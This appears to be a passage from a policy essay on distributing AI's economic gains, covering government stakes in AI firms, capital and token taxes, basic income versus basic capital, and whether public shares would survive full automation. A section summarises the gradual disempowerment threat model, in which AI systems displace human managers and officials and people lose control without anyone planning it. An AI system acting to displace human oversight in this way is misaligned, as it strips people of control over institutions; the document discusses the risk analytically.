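OpenAI has discussed giving the government 5 per cent of the company and wants other AI developers to do the same, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). The talks were at a very early stage in July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5% government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would join.

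If OpenAI is worth $1 trillion, a 5 per cent stake in it that paid out 5 per cent a year would give each American about $7 a year. If every company covered by the Sanders bill gave 5 per cent of its shares, each American would get about $100 a year.

### Regulating a company the state part-owns

A government with shares in an AI company would gain from the company's growth, so it might hesitate to restrict it. Axios points out, for example, that a government with shares in OpenAI would have a financial interest when deciding whether to limit its next release. According to a Tom's Hardware headline, OpenAI raised the idea of a government stake just after the government had delayed one of its models. DeHaven adds that the government also buys from AI companies, taxes and investigates them, and can prosecute them. Zuckerman suspects that this conflict of interest is part of the appeal for the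 companies, which may want protection from regulation and from Chinese competitors.

Governments already have a similar conflict of interest. The United States taxes company profits at 21 per cent, so the Treasury loses money whenever a safety rule reduces profits. But shareholders also gain when investors merely expect higher profits, and every voter would have a stake in a $7 trillion fund. A politician who proposed delaying a dangerous model could be accused of reducing people's payments.

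American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* warns that Sanders's fund could weaken competition between AI companies. American law forbids anyone to be a director of two competing firms, because rivals with shared directors may stop competing. The fund would put directors with identical goals on the board of every large AI company. The bill forbids the fund to coordinate rivals, but American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this. The danger is real, because an owner of half of every AI company would earn more if the companies stopped undercutting one another. Americans would then get bigger dividends but pay higher prices, while people abroad would pay the higher prices and get no dividends.

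David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, warned that public stakes could lead to nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). Many socialists worry instead that a dividend leaves the companies' power untouched.

### Would public shares give the public control?

Altman's 5 per cent would leave control of OpenAI almost unchanged, but Sanders's plan would give the fund half of every class of share, including any with extra votes that founders have kept for themselves. With half of the votes, the fund could block any decision that needs a majority shareholder vote, but it would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass one. Sanders told reporters that he wants the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no", which he thinks Altman's version lacks.

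Seven commissioners would cast the fund's votes. The president would choose them from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and no more than four could belong to the same party. One would represent labour, but neither workers nor users would elect any of them. This falls well short of democratic control by the people a company's decisions affect. However, the commissioners would have to publish how they voted, while private shareholders rarely have to justify their votes to the public.

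The fund would also have no say over working hours at the employers that use AI, where most of the time would be saved. Its directors could press OpenAI to give its own staff a four-day week, but the insurers, law firms and hospitals that use OpenAI's models could still choose layoffs, more output or higher profits. A socialist whose main aim is shorter hours might therefore achieve more with a law on working time than with a fund that owns half of the AI industry.

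### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel propose a tax on capital instead, because under full automation governments would have almost nothing else to tax. They want higher rates on larger fortunes, to stop the richest savers from widening their lead in wealth. They also want the tax to be global, because owners would otherwise move their capital to wherever taxes are lowest.

Albrecht objects that a tax on capital lowers wages as long as production needs workers. If investors keep less of the income from a machine, they build fewer machines, and workers with fewer machines produce less.

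The formula from the earlier discussion of capital's share shows how large this effect could be. Suppose output is 100, workers receive 67 and owners 33, and the elasticity of substitution is one. Investors build machines until each earns 6 per cent a year. The government then takes half of all income from capital. If investors still require 6 per cent after tax, a machine must earn 12 per cent before tax, so they let the stock of machines shrink until the return reaches that level.

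| | No tax | 50% tax on capital income |
|---|---|---|
| Machines (no tax = 100) | 100 | 35 |
| Output | 100 | 71 |
| Wages | 67 | 47 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 12 |
| Wages plus all the revenue | 67 | 59 |

In this example, workers end up worse off even if they receive all the tax revenue. The example is deliberately severe. Investors might accept a lower return instead of saving so much less, as they do in the model by Moll and colleagues, and the stock of machines would take decades to shrink. But the example shows why a high tax on all capital could be a mistake while most people still live on wages.

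Once machines can replace people at everything, wages no longer depend on how many machines there are, so a tax cannot reduce wages by discouraging investment. Albrecht is therefore partly arguing about a different stage of automation from Trammell and Patel, and both sides could be right about the stage they have in mind.

A very high tax could still be costly under full automation, because it slows growth. Suppose $100 of capital earns 20 per cent a year and its owners reinvest everything left after tax. A 50 per cent tax raises $10 in the first year, and a 10 per cent tax raises only $2. But the capital grows by 10 per cent a year under the high tax and by 18 per cent under the low one. After about 23 years the low tax raises more a year, but people who have already lost their jobs could not wait that long.

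A global tax would be hard to arrange. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large companies should pay at least 15 per cent of their profits in tax, but in January 2026 they exempted American companies from important parts of the deal. The Sanders bill is meant to work without other countries' cooperation. It would treat a company that moved abroad as still American if its old shareholders kept most of it, or if its managers and a quarter of its staff or income stayed in the United States. The bill could do less about founders who set up their next company abroad. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, mention taxing each company according to its sales in the country. This would be harder to avoid, because a company can move its headquarters more easily than it can give up its American customers.

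### Which tax for which stage?

Growiec and colleagues compare the main proposals at three stages of AI development. AI is first a tool that people use, then does some essential tasks by itself, and finally does all of them. At each stage, they ask which input is scarce, because its owners will receive most of the income.

They expect the share that goes to AI software to rise at first and then fall towards zero. Software soon becomes plentiful because a company can copy it onto every available chip. As long as some tasks still need people, human work stays scarce and workers keep a substantial share. Under full automation, the scarce inputs are the chips, robots and other equipment that the software runs on. Nvidia's profits are consistent with this, though a few developers with no close rivals might keep the price of software high. The model does not specify how much market power companies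 have.

A bill proposed in 2026 would tax tokens, the units in which AI companies charge, to pay for jobs in housing, infrastructure and care if AI causes mass unemployment (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Growiec and colleagues think that such a tax could reduce inequality in the short run, perhaps more than a general tax on capital, because so few people own AI companies. Later, it would raise a shrinking share of national income. It would also make AI more expensive to use. A fixed tax per token would become a larger share of the price as competition pushed the price down.

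Growiec and colleagues conclude that only policies aimed at hardware and other physical capital would keep working under full automation. But they deliberately leave out how people decide to save and invest, so they cannot weigh the benefit of a high tax against the investment it discourages. They find that a 100 per cent tax on capital gives everyone an equal income in their framework, without considering who would then build new data centres.

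### Basic income or basic capital?

A government could use a tax to pay people a basic income, or it could give them capital and let them live on the returns. The second idea is known as universal basic capital. Sanders's fund is a version of it in which the government holds the shares for everyone.

Paying everyone the same basic income narrows the ratio between high and low incomes but leaves the dollar gap unchanged. If two people with incomes of $20,000 and $100,000 each receive $10,000, the gap is still $80,000, but the richer one now has 3.7 times as much as the other instead of five times. Growiec and colleagues treat a basic income as neutral for inequality until one knows who pays for it, which is true only of the dollar gap. They are right that the source of the money matters more. A basic income paid for by a tax on wages would mostly move money between workers, and would lose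 its funding as wages disappeared.

A basic income funded by a tax on capital can give people the same income as "basic capital", an equal share of the capital itself. But a basic income of $10,000 stays at $10,000 unless the government raises it, while a share of all capital grows with the economy. Under the tax, the owners keep the capital, so they have a reason to hide it, move it abroad or lobby for a smaller basic income. Basic capital reduces that incentive by making everyone an owner, though it is unclear whether either arrangement would survive once owners no longer need workers.

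Basic capital works only if people cannot sell their shares. In the early 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many poor people sold theirs cheaply to investors who became very rich. A ban on selling prevents this, but it also stops people from selling their shares to pay urgent debts.

California issued an executive order on universal basic capital in May 2026. An executive order cannot create a tax or transfer anyone's shares, so a working scheme would need a law or a public vote. A state would also be more exposed to capital flight than the whole country, because a company can leave California without leaving the United States.

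### What the companies have promised

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. When it set up a company in 2019 to raise money, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond the limits would go to the nonprofit. In October 2025 OpenAI removed the cap and gave investors ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26 per cent, then worth roughly $130 billion, and kept the power to appoint the company's directors. It will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

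Whether the public lost from this exchange depends on how well OpenAI does. Suppose the investors' caps had totalled $600 billion. If the company eventually paid out $500 billion, investors would have taken all of it under the cap, while a 26 per cent stake gives the foundation $130 billion. If it paid out $10 trillion, the foundation would have received $9.4 trillion under the cap and receives $2.6 trillion from the stake, plus whatever the extra shares bring. The cap was designed for a future where one company earns a large part of the world's income, and OpenAI gave up most of that protection. The foundation is also a grant-making charity, with no duty to pay an income to people who lose their jobs.

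A windfall clause would restore some of the protection at any company that signed one. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that companies promise to give away part of their profits if those profits reach an enormous size, measured as a share of world output. The promise costs little to make today because such profits are unlikely.

Suppose a company signs a clause under which it owes nothing on profits below 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent on profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent, and 20 per cent on those between 1 and 10 per cent. World output is about $120 trillion a year. Nvidia, at its recent rate of profit, would owe about $1.4 billion, or 17 cents for each person on Earth. A company with yearly profits of $6 trillion would owe about $970 billion, or roughly $120 per person. The clause is therefore insurance against one company making extreme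 profits, and would do nothing for someone who loses a job in 2027. No frontier AI company is known to have signed one.

Companies have also published proposals for governments. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) suggests a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in June 2026 that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, much of the workforce will probably need long-term income support. Roll Call reports that he suggested paying for a basic income with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax, and also raised the idea of capital accounts for everyone. Sanders told Roll Call that it is hard to negotiate with AI executives whose companies can spend against their opponents in elections.

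These commitments differ mainly in who could enforce them.

| Commitment | What people would get | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's profit cap | Everything above the investors' limits, through a charity | It was, until OpenAI replaced it in 2025 |
| The OpenAI Foundation's shares | Grants | Yes: the foundation owns them, and state attorneys general can hold it to its charitable purpose |
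| Windfall clause | Part of any enormous profits | Only for a company that signs one |
| Anthropic's founders' pledge to give away 80 per cent of their wealth | Donations | Probably not |
| OpenAI's and Amodei's policy proposals | Whatever governments make law | No |

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, a legal form that requires directors to balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under the law of Delaware, where both are registered, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce that balance, so losing a job to the company's AI gives a worker no right to do so. Anthropic has gone further by letting a trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, elect a majority of its board. This gives people other than investors some control over the company, but the public still has no claim on its profits.

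### Shares for workers and for the people behind the data

The simplest way to carry out Richard Freeman's proposal for worker ownership is to give employees shares in the firm they work for. If the firm uses AI to cut costs and its profits rise, staff share in the gains. But this ties a worker's job and savings to the same company. If a translation agency goes bankrupt because customers use chatbots, its staff lose both. Shares in the companies that sell the chatbots would protect them better, which is an argument for a fund that holds shares across the whole economy.

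Workers can also have a say in how a company is run without owning any of it. Germany's largest companies must give employees half of the seats on their supervisory boards, though the shareholders' side can break a tie. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) found that requiring smaller German companies to give workers a third of the seats did not raise wages, but did lead the companies to invest more in equipment. Fears that worker directors would deter investment therefore seem exaggerated, as do hopes that a minority of seats would win workers a larger share of the gains.

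The RadicalxChange movement, founded by the economist Glen Weyl, argues for data equity, the idea that people whose writing, pictures and clicks helped to train a model should share in what it earns. One person has almost no power to demand a share, because a model trained without their posts would work just as well. RadicalxChange therefore favours data coalitions, which would negotiate for many people at once, as a union does.

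Each person would receive little if companies shared their revenue widely. OpenAI and Anthropic together bring in $105 billion a year, and a tenth of that, divided among some five billion internet users, is about $2 each a year. Groups with a clear legal claim can get much more. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion for downloading pirated copies of their books, or about $3,000 per book. The judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the payment compensated authors for piracy and gave them no continuing share of the profits.

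A coalition's main threat is to withhold data, but companies have already collected most of what people wrote before 2026, and they increasingly train models on text that other models produce. The threat is more serious when it comes from people with new and specialised knowledge, such as surgeons or machinists, whose work AI companies still need to record. They could bargain for a continuing share of the gains before they hand over that knowledge. People whose knowledge is already in the models would have to rely on a tax or a public fund.

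## Would a public share last once human labour is not needed?

A tax or a public fund can support people only as long as the government keeps it. In the past, governments and employers had practical reasons to share. Workers could strike, citizens paid most of the taxes, and rulers needed ordinary people to fight in their armies. Machines that could do every kind of work would remove these reasons. The strongest version of the argument about ownership is that whoever controlled the machines could then stop sharing, whatever an earlier parliament had promised.

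### Why elites gave people the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to poorer people, who were likely to tax them, because the elites feared revolution. In their account, poor people would not have believed a mere promise to share.

Suppose a country has 80 poor people who each earn 10 a year and 20 rich people who each earn 60. The rich can avoid any tax above 50 per cent, and the government divides the revenue equally among everyone. With a 50 per cent tax, each poor person ends up with 15 and each rich person with 40. A revolution would destroy almost half of the country's wealth, but the poor would seize the rest and have 13 each. The poor can organise a revolution only in some years, such as during a slump.

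If the rich agree to the tax only in dangerous years, and one year in five is dangerous, the poor average 11 a year. They would do better to revolt while they can. If the poor have the vote, they can impose the tax every year and get 15, so they have no reason to revolt. The rich keep 40 each instead of losing everything.

The poor need the vote less when they can threaten revolt more often. If they could revolt in four years out of five, the tax would bring them 14 a year on average, enough that they could accept it without the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state before it became a democracy.

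In 1831 the British prime minister, Earl Grey, said he was proposing reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Riots in Hyde Park came a year before the 1867 reform, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. But Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, competition between parties and pressure from the middle class also played a part, especially in winning women the vote.

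Von Knebel (*Tearing at the Seams?*, 2026) doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason countries became democratic, because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. This is a poor test, since a crowd can frighten a government without many guns. He gives more weight to rulers' need for soldiers, wartime taxes and educated workers, which machines could also remove. The argument that a public share would not last is weaker if much of democracy's history is explained by party competition or a belief in equal rights, since machines would not remove these.

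In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor have power because they can seize the country's wealth, whether or not they have jobs. Automating offices and factories would leave that power intact, but automating the police and the army might not. A passage from their later book, which Cochrane quotes in *Thought Provokers*, also counts strikes as a threat. Full automation would, almost by definition, leave no workers to strike.

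### From lost leverage to lost rights

In *Is democracy a fad?*, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel (2021) applies this theory to automation. Factory owners had less to fear from democracy than landowners did, because a factory is harder to divide than an estate and its owner can build the next one abroad. Refusing reform was also riskier for them, because they faced crowds in the cities and governments relied on mass armies. Garfinkel thinks automation would reverse both changes, because people without wages would demand much more from owners and machines could suppress protests.

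He adds that democracy was very rare for about five thousand years and has been common for only about two hundred. This is weak evidence by itself that democracy won't last. Witch-hunting in Europe rose and fell within a couple of centuries, but Christianity and Islam have lasted far longer.

*The intelligence curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares income from AI with income from oil. Governments build schools and roads partly because productive citizens pay more tax. A "rentier state", which lives mainly on oil or a similar resource, gains little tax this way, and a government that lived on taxes from AI companies might gain none. Drago and Laine argue that such a state would lose its economic reason to pay for schools even if parents always wanted human teachers. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Company taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's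 revenue in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30 per cent of Norway's and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's.

Garfinkel, Drago and Laine mostly describe powerful people who no longer have a reason to share. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence without anyone planning it. At present, people influence institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also because institutions cannot run without them. For example, a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, and an official can apply a harsh rule leniently.

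Competition would gradually remove human managers and officers. A company that kept human managers would lose business to one that let AI decide faster, and a state that kept human officers might fall behind its rivals. Elections could continue while ministers asked AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law meant. People might still live comfortably but have little say, or AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy. The owners of AI companies could lose control too, and how to divide income among humans would then matter less.

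*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, and similar accounts for assuming that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose power. That is a lot to assume, because a gradual loss gives people time to notice and object. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that the pressures behind this loss reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on shaping policy and public opinion, so the state may no longer be able to stop the process by the time voters want it to.

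### Do governments with oil money neglect their citizens?

The strongest finding about oil is that it helps autocrats stay in power. In *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, Michael Ross (2015) reports that autocracies with and without oil were equally likely to become democracies between 1960 and 1979, but after 1979 those without oil were almost three times as likely to. The usual explanation is that oil lets a ruler keep taxes low and buy off opponents.

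Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, object that oil states may differ from other countries in lasting ways that have nothing to do with oil. They followed countries from 1800 to 2006 and found no general tendency for resources to block democracy. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and point out that no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, so most of the period could not reveal an effect. Many oil states became more democratic, but other countries did so faster. When Andersen and Ross allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980, they found a strong effect after that date.

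Ross took part in this dispute, so his review is not neutral. But *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2014) combined the results of 29 studies and also found a negative link between oil and democracy, though it varied by region. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, think there is still no consensus on whether a general curse exists, but accept that oil stabilises autocracies. *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll) finds that oil has not transformed politics in Guyana, although production began only in 2019.

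Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms, and oil began to hold back democracy only after that. This is a problem for socialists who want the state to own the AI industry, because a government with its own AI income would depend less on taxpayers. But if private owners kept the income, they could use it to buy influence over the government. The oil evidence is therefore a reason to prefer individually owned shares or payments fixed by law over money that ministers can spend as they like.

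Ross also describes an experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia, in which exposure to taxation led people to monitor officials more closely but a windfall did not. People who live on a public dividend might similarly watch less closely how the government manages the fund, though they would have more at stake than villagers who receive a single windfall.

### Norway and the other oil states

When Norway found oil in the late 1960s, it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had an honest civil service. Drago and Laine treat Norway as proof that good institutions can break the resource curse, but doubt that many countries could copy it. Norway still gets about 70 per cent of its public revenue from sources other than oil, and it needs its citizens as nurses, engineers and soldiers. Its example shows that a strong democracy can share a windfall, but not that it would keep sharing if the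 state needed nothing from its people.

Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, compared each of 12 oil countries with a composite of similar countries without large oil discoveries. After the oil countries' discoveries peaked, their democracy scores ended up 8 per cent lower, on average, than those of the composites. Countries that were already very democratic, such as India and Colombia, were unaffected.

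This supports the idea that early democracy protects people, but the evidence covers only 12 countries, and Masi and Ricciuti studied what happened when discoveries began to decline rather than when the money first arrived. Ahmadov's results suggest that a country's broader economic and political institutions matter more than whether it was previously a democracy, so elections alone may offer little protection. Windfalls can also damage a democracy without ending it. Ross cites a study of Brazilian towns in which a 10 per cent rise in windfall-like grants raised the corruption that auditors found by 10 to 12 percentage points.

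Oman and Equatorial Guinea, both autocracies, are closer comparisons to a government that does not need its people's taxes. Each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, according to the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers in Oman and other Gulf monarchies built welfare states because they faced credible threats of revolt. If they are right, people who are not useful to their government can still get a share, as long as it has reason to fear them.

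### Could people keep power without being needed?

Trammell and Patel argue that redistribution should become easier under full automation, as long as democracy lasts. Governments now limit taxes partly because higher taxes might lead people to work less or start fewer businesses, but an economy run by machines would not depend on either. Voters may also see income from inherited machines as less deserved than wages. High taxes could still discourage investment, as the previous section explained. And even if a willing government could redistribute more easily, it might not remain willing.

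A modest income for everyone might at least cost little. Paying every American $20,000 a year would take about 21 per cent of national income today, but only 2.1 per cent if national income grew tenfold. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that a very small tax would be enough if the government could enforce it, but he points out that once people have no leverage, any transfer to them is charity.

Drago and Laine worry that a country which paid a basic income would fall behind rivals that invested the money instead. In the previous section's fully automated economy, where capital earns 20 per cent a year, spending 2.1 per cent of output on a basic income would reduce growth from 20 to about 19.6 per cent. After 30 years, the country's economy would be about 10 per cent smaller than that of a rival that paid none. Competition is therefore a weak objection to a modest income, though a stronger one to near-equality.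 Heavy taxes would also drive investment abroad faster than they do now. Trammell and Patel calculate that at a 5 per cent return, reinvested profits take around a decade to leave twice as much capital in a low-tax country as in a high-tax one, but at a 100 per cent return they take a year.

Trammell and Patel argue that people who lost the political power that comes from being necessary for production might still have power from being able to cause destruction, since AI could make it easier for almost anyone to create a dangerous virus. They hope that societies could find a less dangerous way to keep power widely shared. They compare this to people going to the gym, rather than returning to physical labour, once work stopped keeping them fit.

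The distinction fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which the poor get the vote because they could do so much damage. But Kulveit replied in a comment on the essay that a virus would harm people more than a state that runs on machines. He added that if ordinary people were so dangerous, rulers would want fewer of them. He is right that the threat of such damage would be a terrible basis for democracy, because even an elected government would have a reason to watch everyone constantly.

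A safer option is to keep people in positions where they can refuse orders. The law could require human judges, election officials and military commanders even if machines did the work better. AI systems could refuse some orders too, as Anthropic already asks Claude to do. But anyone who can retrain these systems can probably make them stop refusing.

Pensioners and children already receive income without working, but they are a weak test of whether a public share would last once labour is not needed. Pensioners vote, most workers expect to retire, and children have parents and will probably pay taxes one day. People with severe lifelong disabilities are a better test, because many of them have never been able to strike or pay much tax. Rich countries support them, though often not generously. This shows that people will support others who have little power over them. But the voters who pay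 for this support are a large part of the population, and a few owners supporting everyone else might behave differently.

Some human work may also stay in demand, as Imas expects. This work would pay wages but might give people little political power, because a strike by musicians, for example, would not stop a government whose army, tax office and power stations ran without people.

Most owners would not be needed either. A shareholder in a fully automated company receives income because courts enforce her claim, whether or not she does anything useful. If Mowshowitz is right to doubt that today's property rights would last, ordinary shareholders would have almost as much reason as people on a basic income to want courts that keep enforcing existing claims.

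### Why the order of events matters

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that governments would take back what people already have once those people lost their leverage. Acemoglu and Robinson explain why elites granted the vote, but they assume in their model that nobody can withdraw it. The oil evidence mostly concerns autocracies that never became democratic, and the results for existing democracies are mixed. Anyone trying to take away an established right has to defeat the voters, courts and officials who defend it. People who first demanded a share after full automation would need the consent of owners who had no practical reason to agree.

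People can lose established rights. France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, took it away from 2.8 million of them in 1850, and had a coup in 1851. Von Knebel cites research finding that only a fifth of democracies avoid collapse once they start to become autocratic. These failures happened while governments still needed workers and soldiers, which shows that this need was not enough to guarantee democracy's survival.

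In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson consider the possibility of coups and argue that democracy is less secure in very unequal countries because it costs the rich more there. The earlier example, with total income still at 2,000, shows how automation could raise that cost.

| | Income before tax: poor / rich | Income after a 50% tax: poor / rich | What democracy costs each rich person |
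|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 10 / 60 | 15 / 40 | 20 |
| Full automation, the rich own everything | 0 / 100 | 10 / 60 | 40 |
| Full automation, everyone owns an equal share of half the capital | 10 / 60 | 15 / 40 | 20 |

If the rich own all the machines, each of them gains twice as much from ending democracy as before automation. Automated police could also make a coup easier. If everyone already owns an equal share of half the capital, the gain from a coup is no larger than before automation. Wide ownership would therefore make a coup less tempting, but a successful coup could still take those shares.

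Wide ownership would also help if democracy survived but stopped redistributing. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues explain in *Democracy, Redistribution, and Inequality* that this can happen when the rich capture the political system or when governments mainly serve the middle class. A basic income would then last only if each new parliament were willing to fund it, whereas shares would keep paying unless parliament took them away.

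The best time to establish such rights is while people can still strike to defend them and soldiers can still refuse orders. Acemoglu and Robinson note that excluding voters becomes harder once they have formed political parties, which takes time. The Frenchmen who lost the vote in 1850 had held it for only about two years. Similarly, a fund that had paid people for thirty years before full automation would have far more defenders than one that parliament created the year before.
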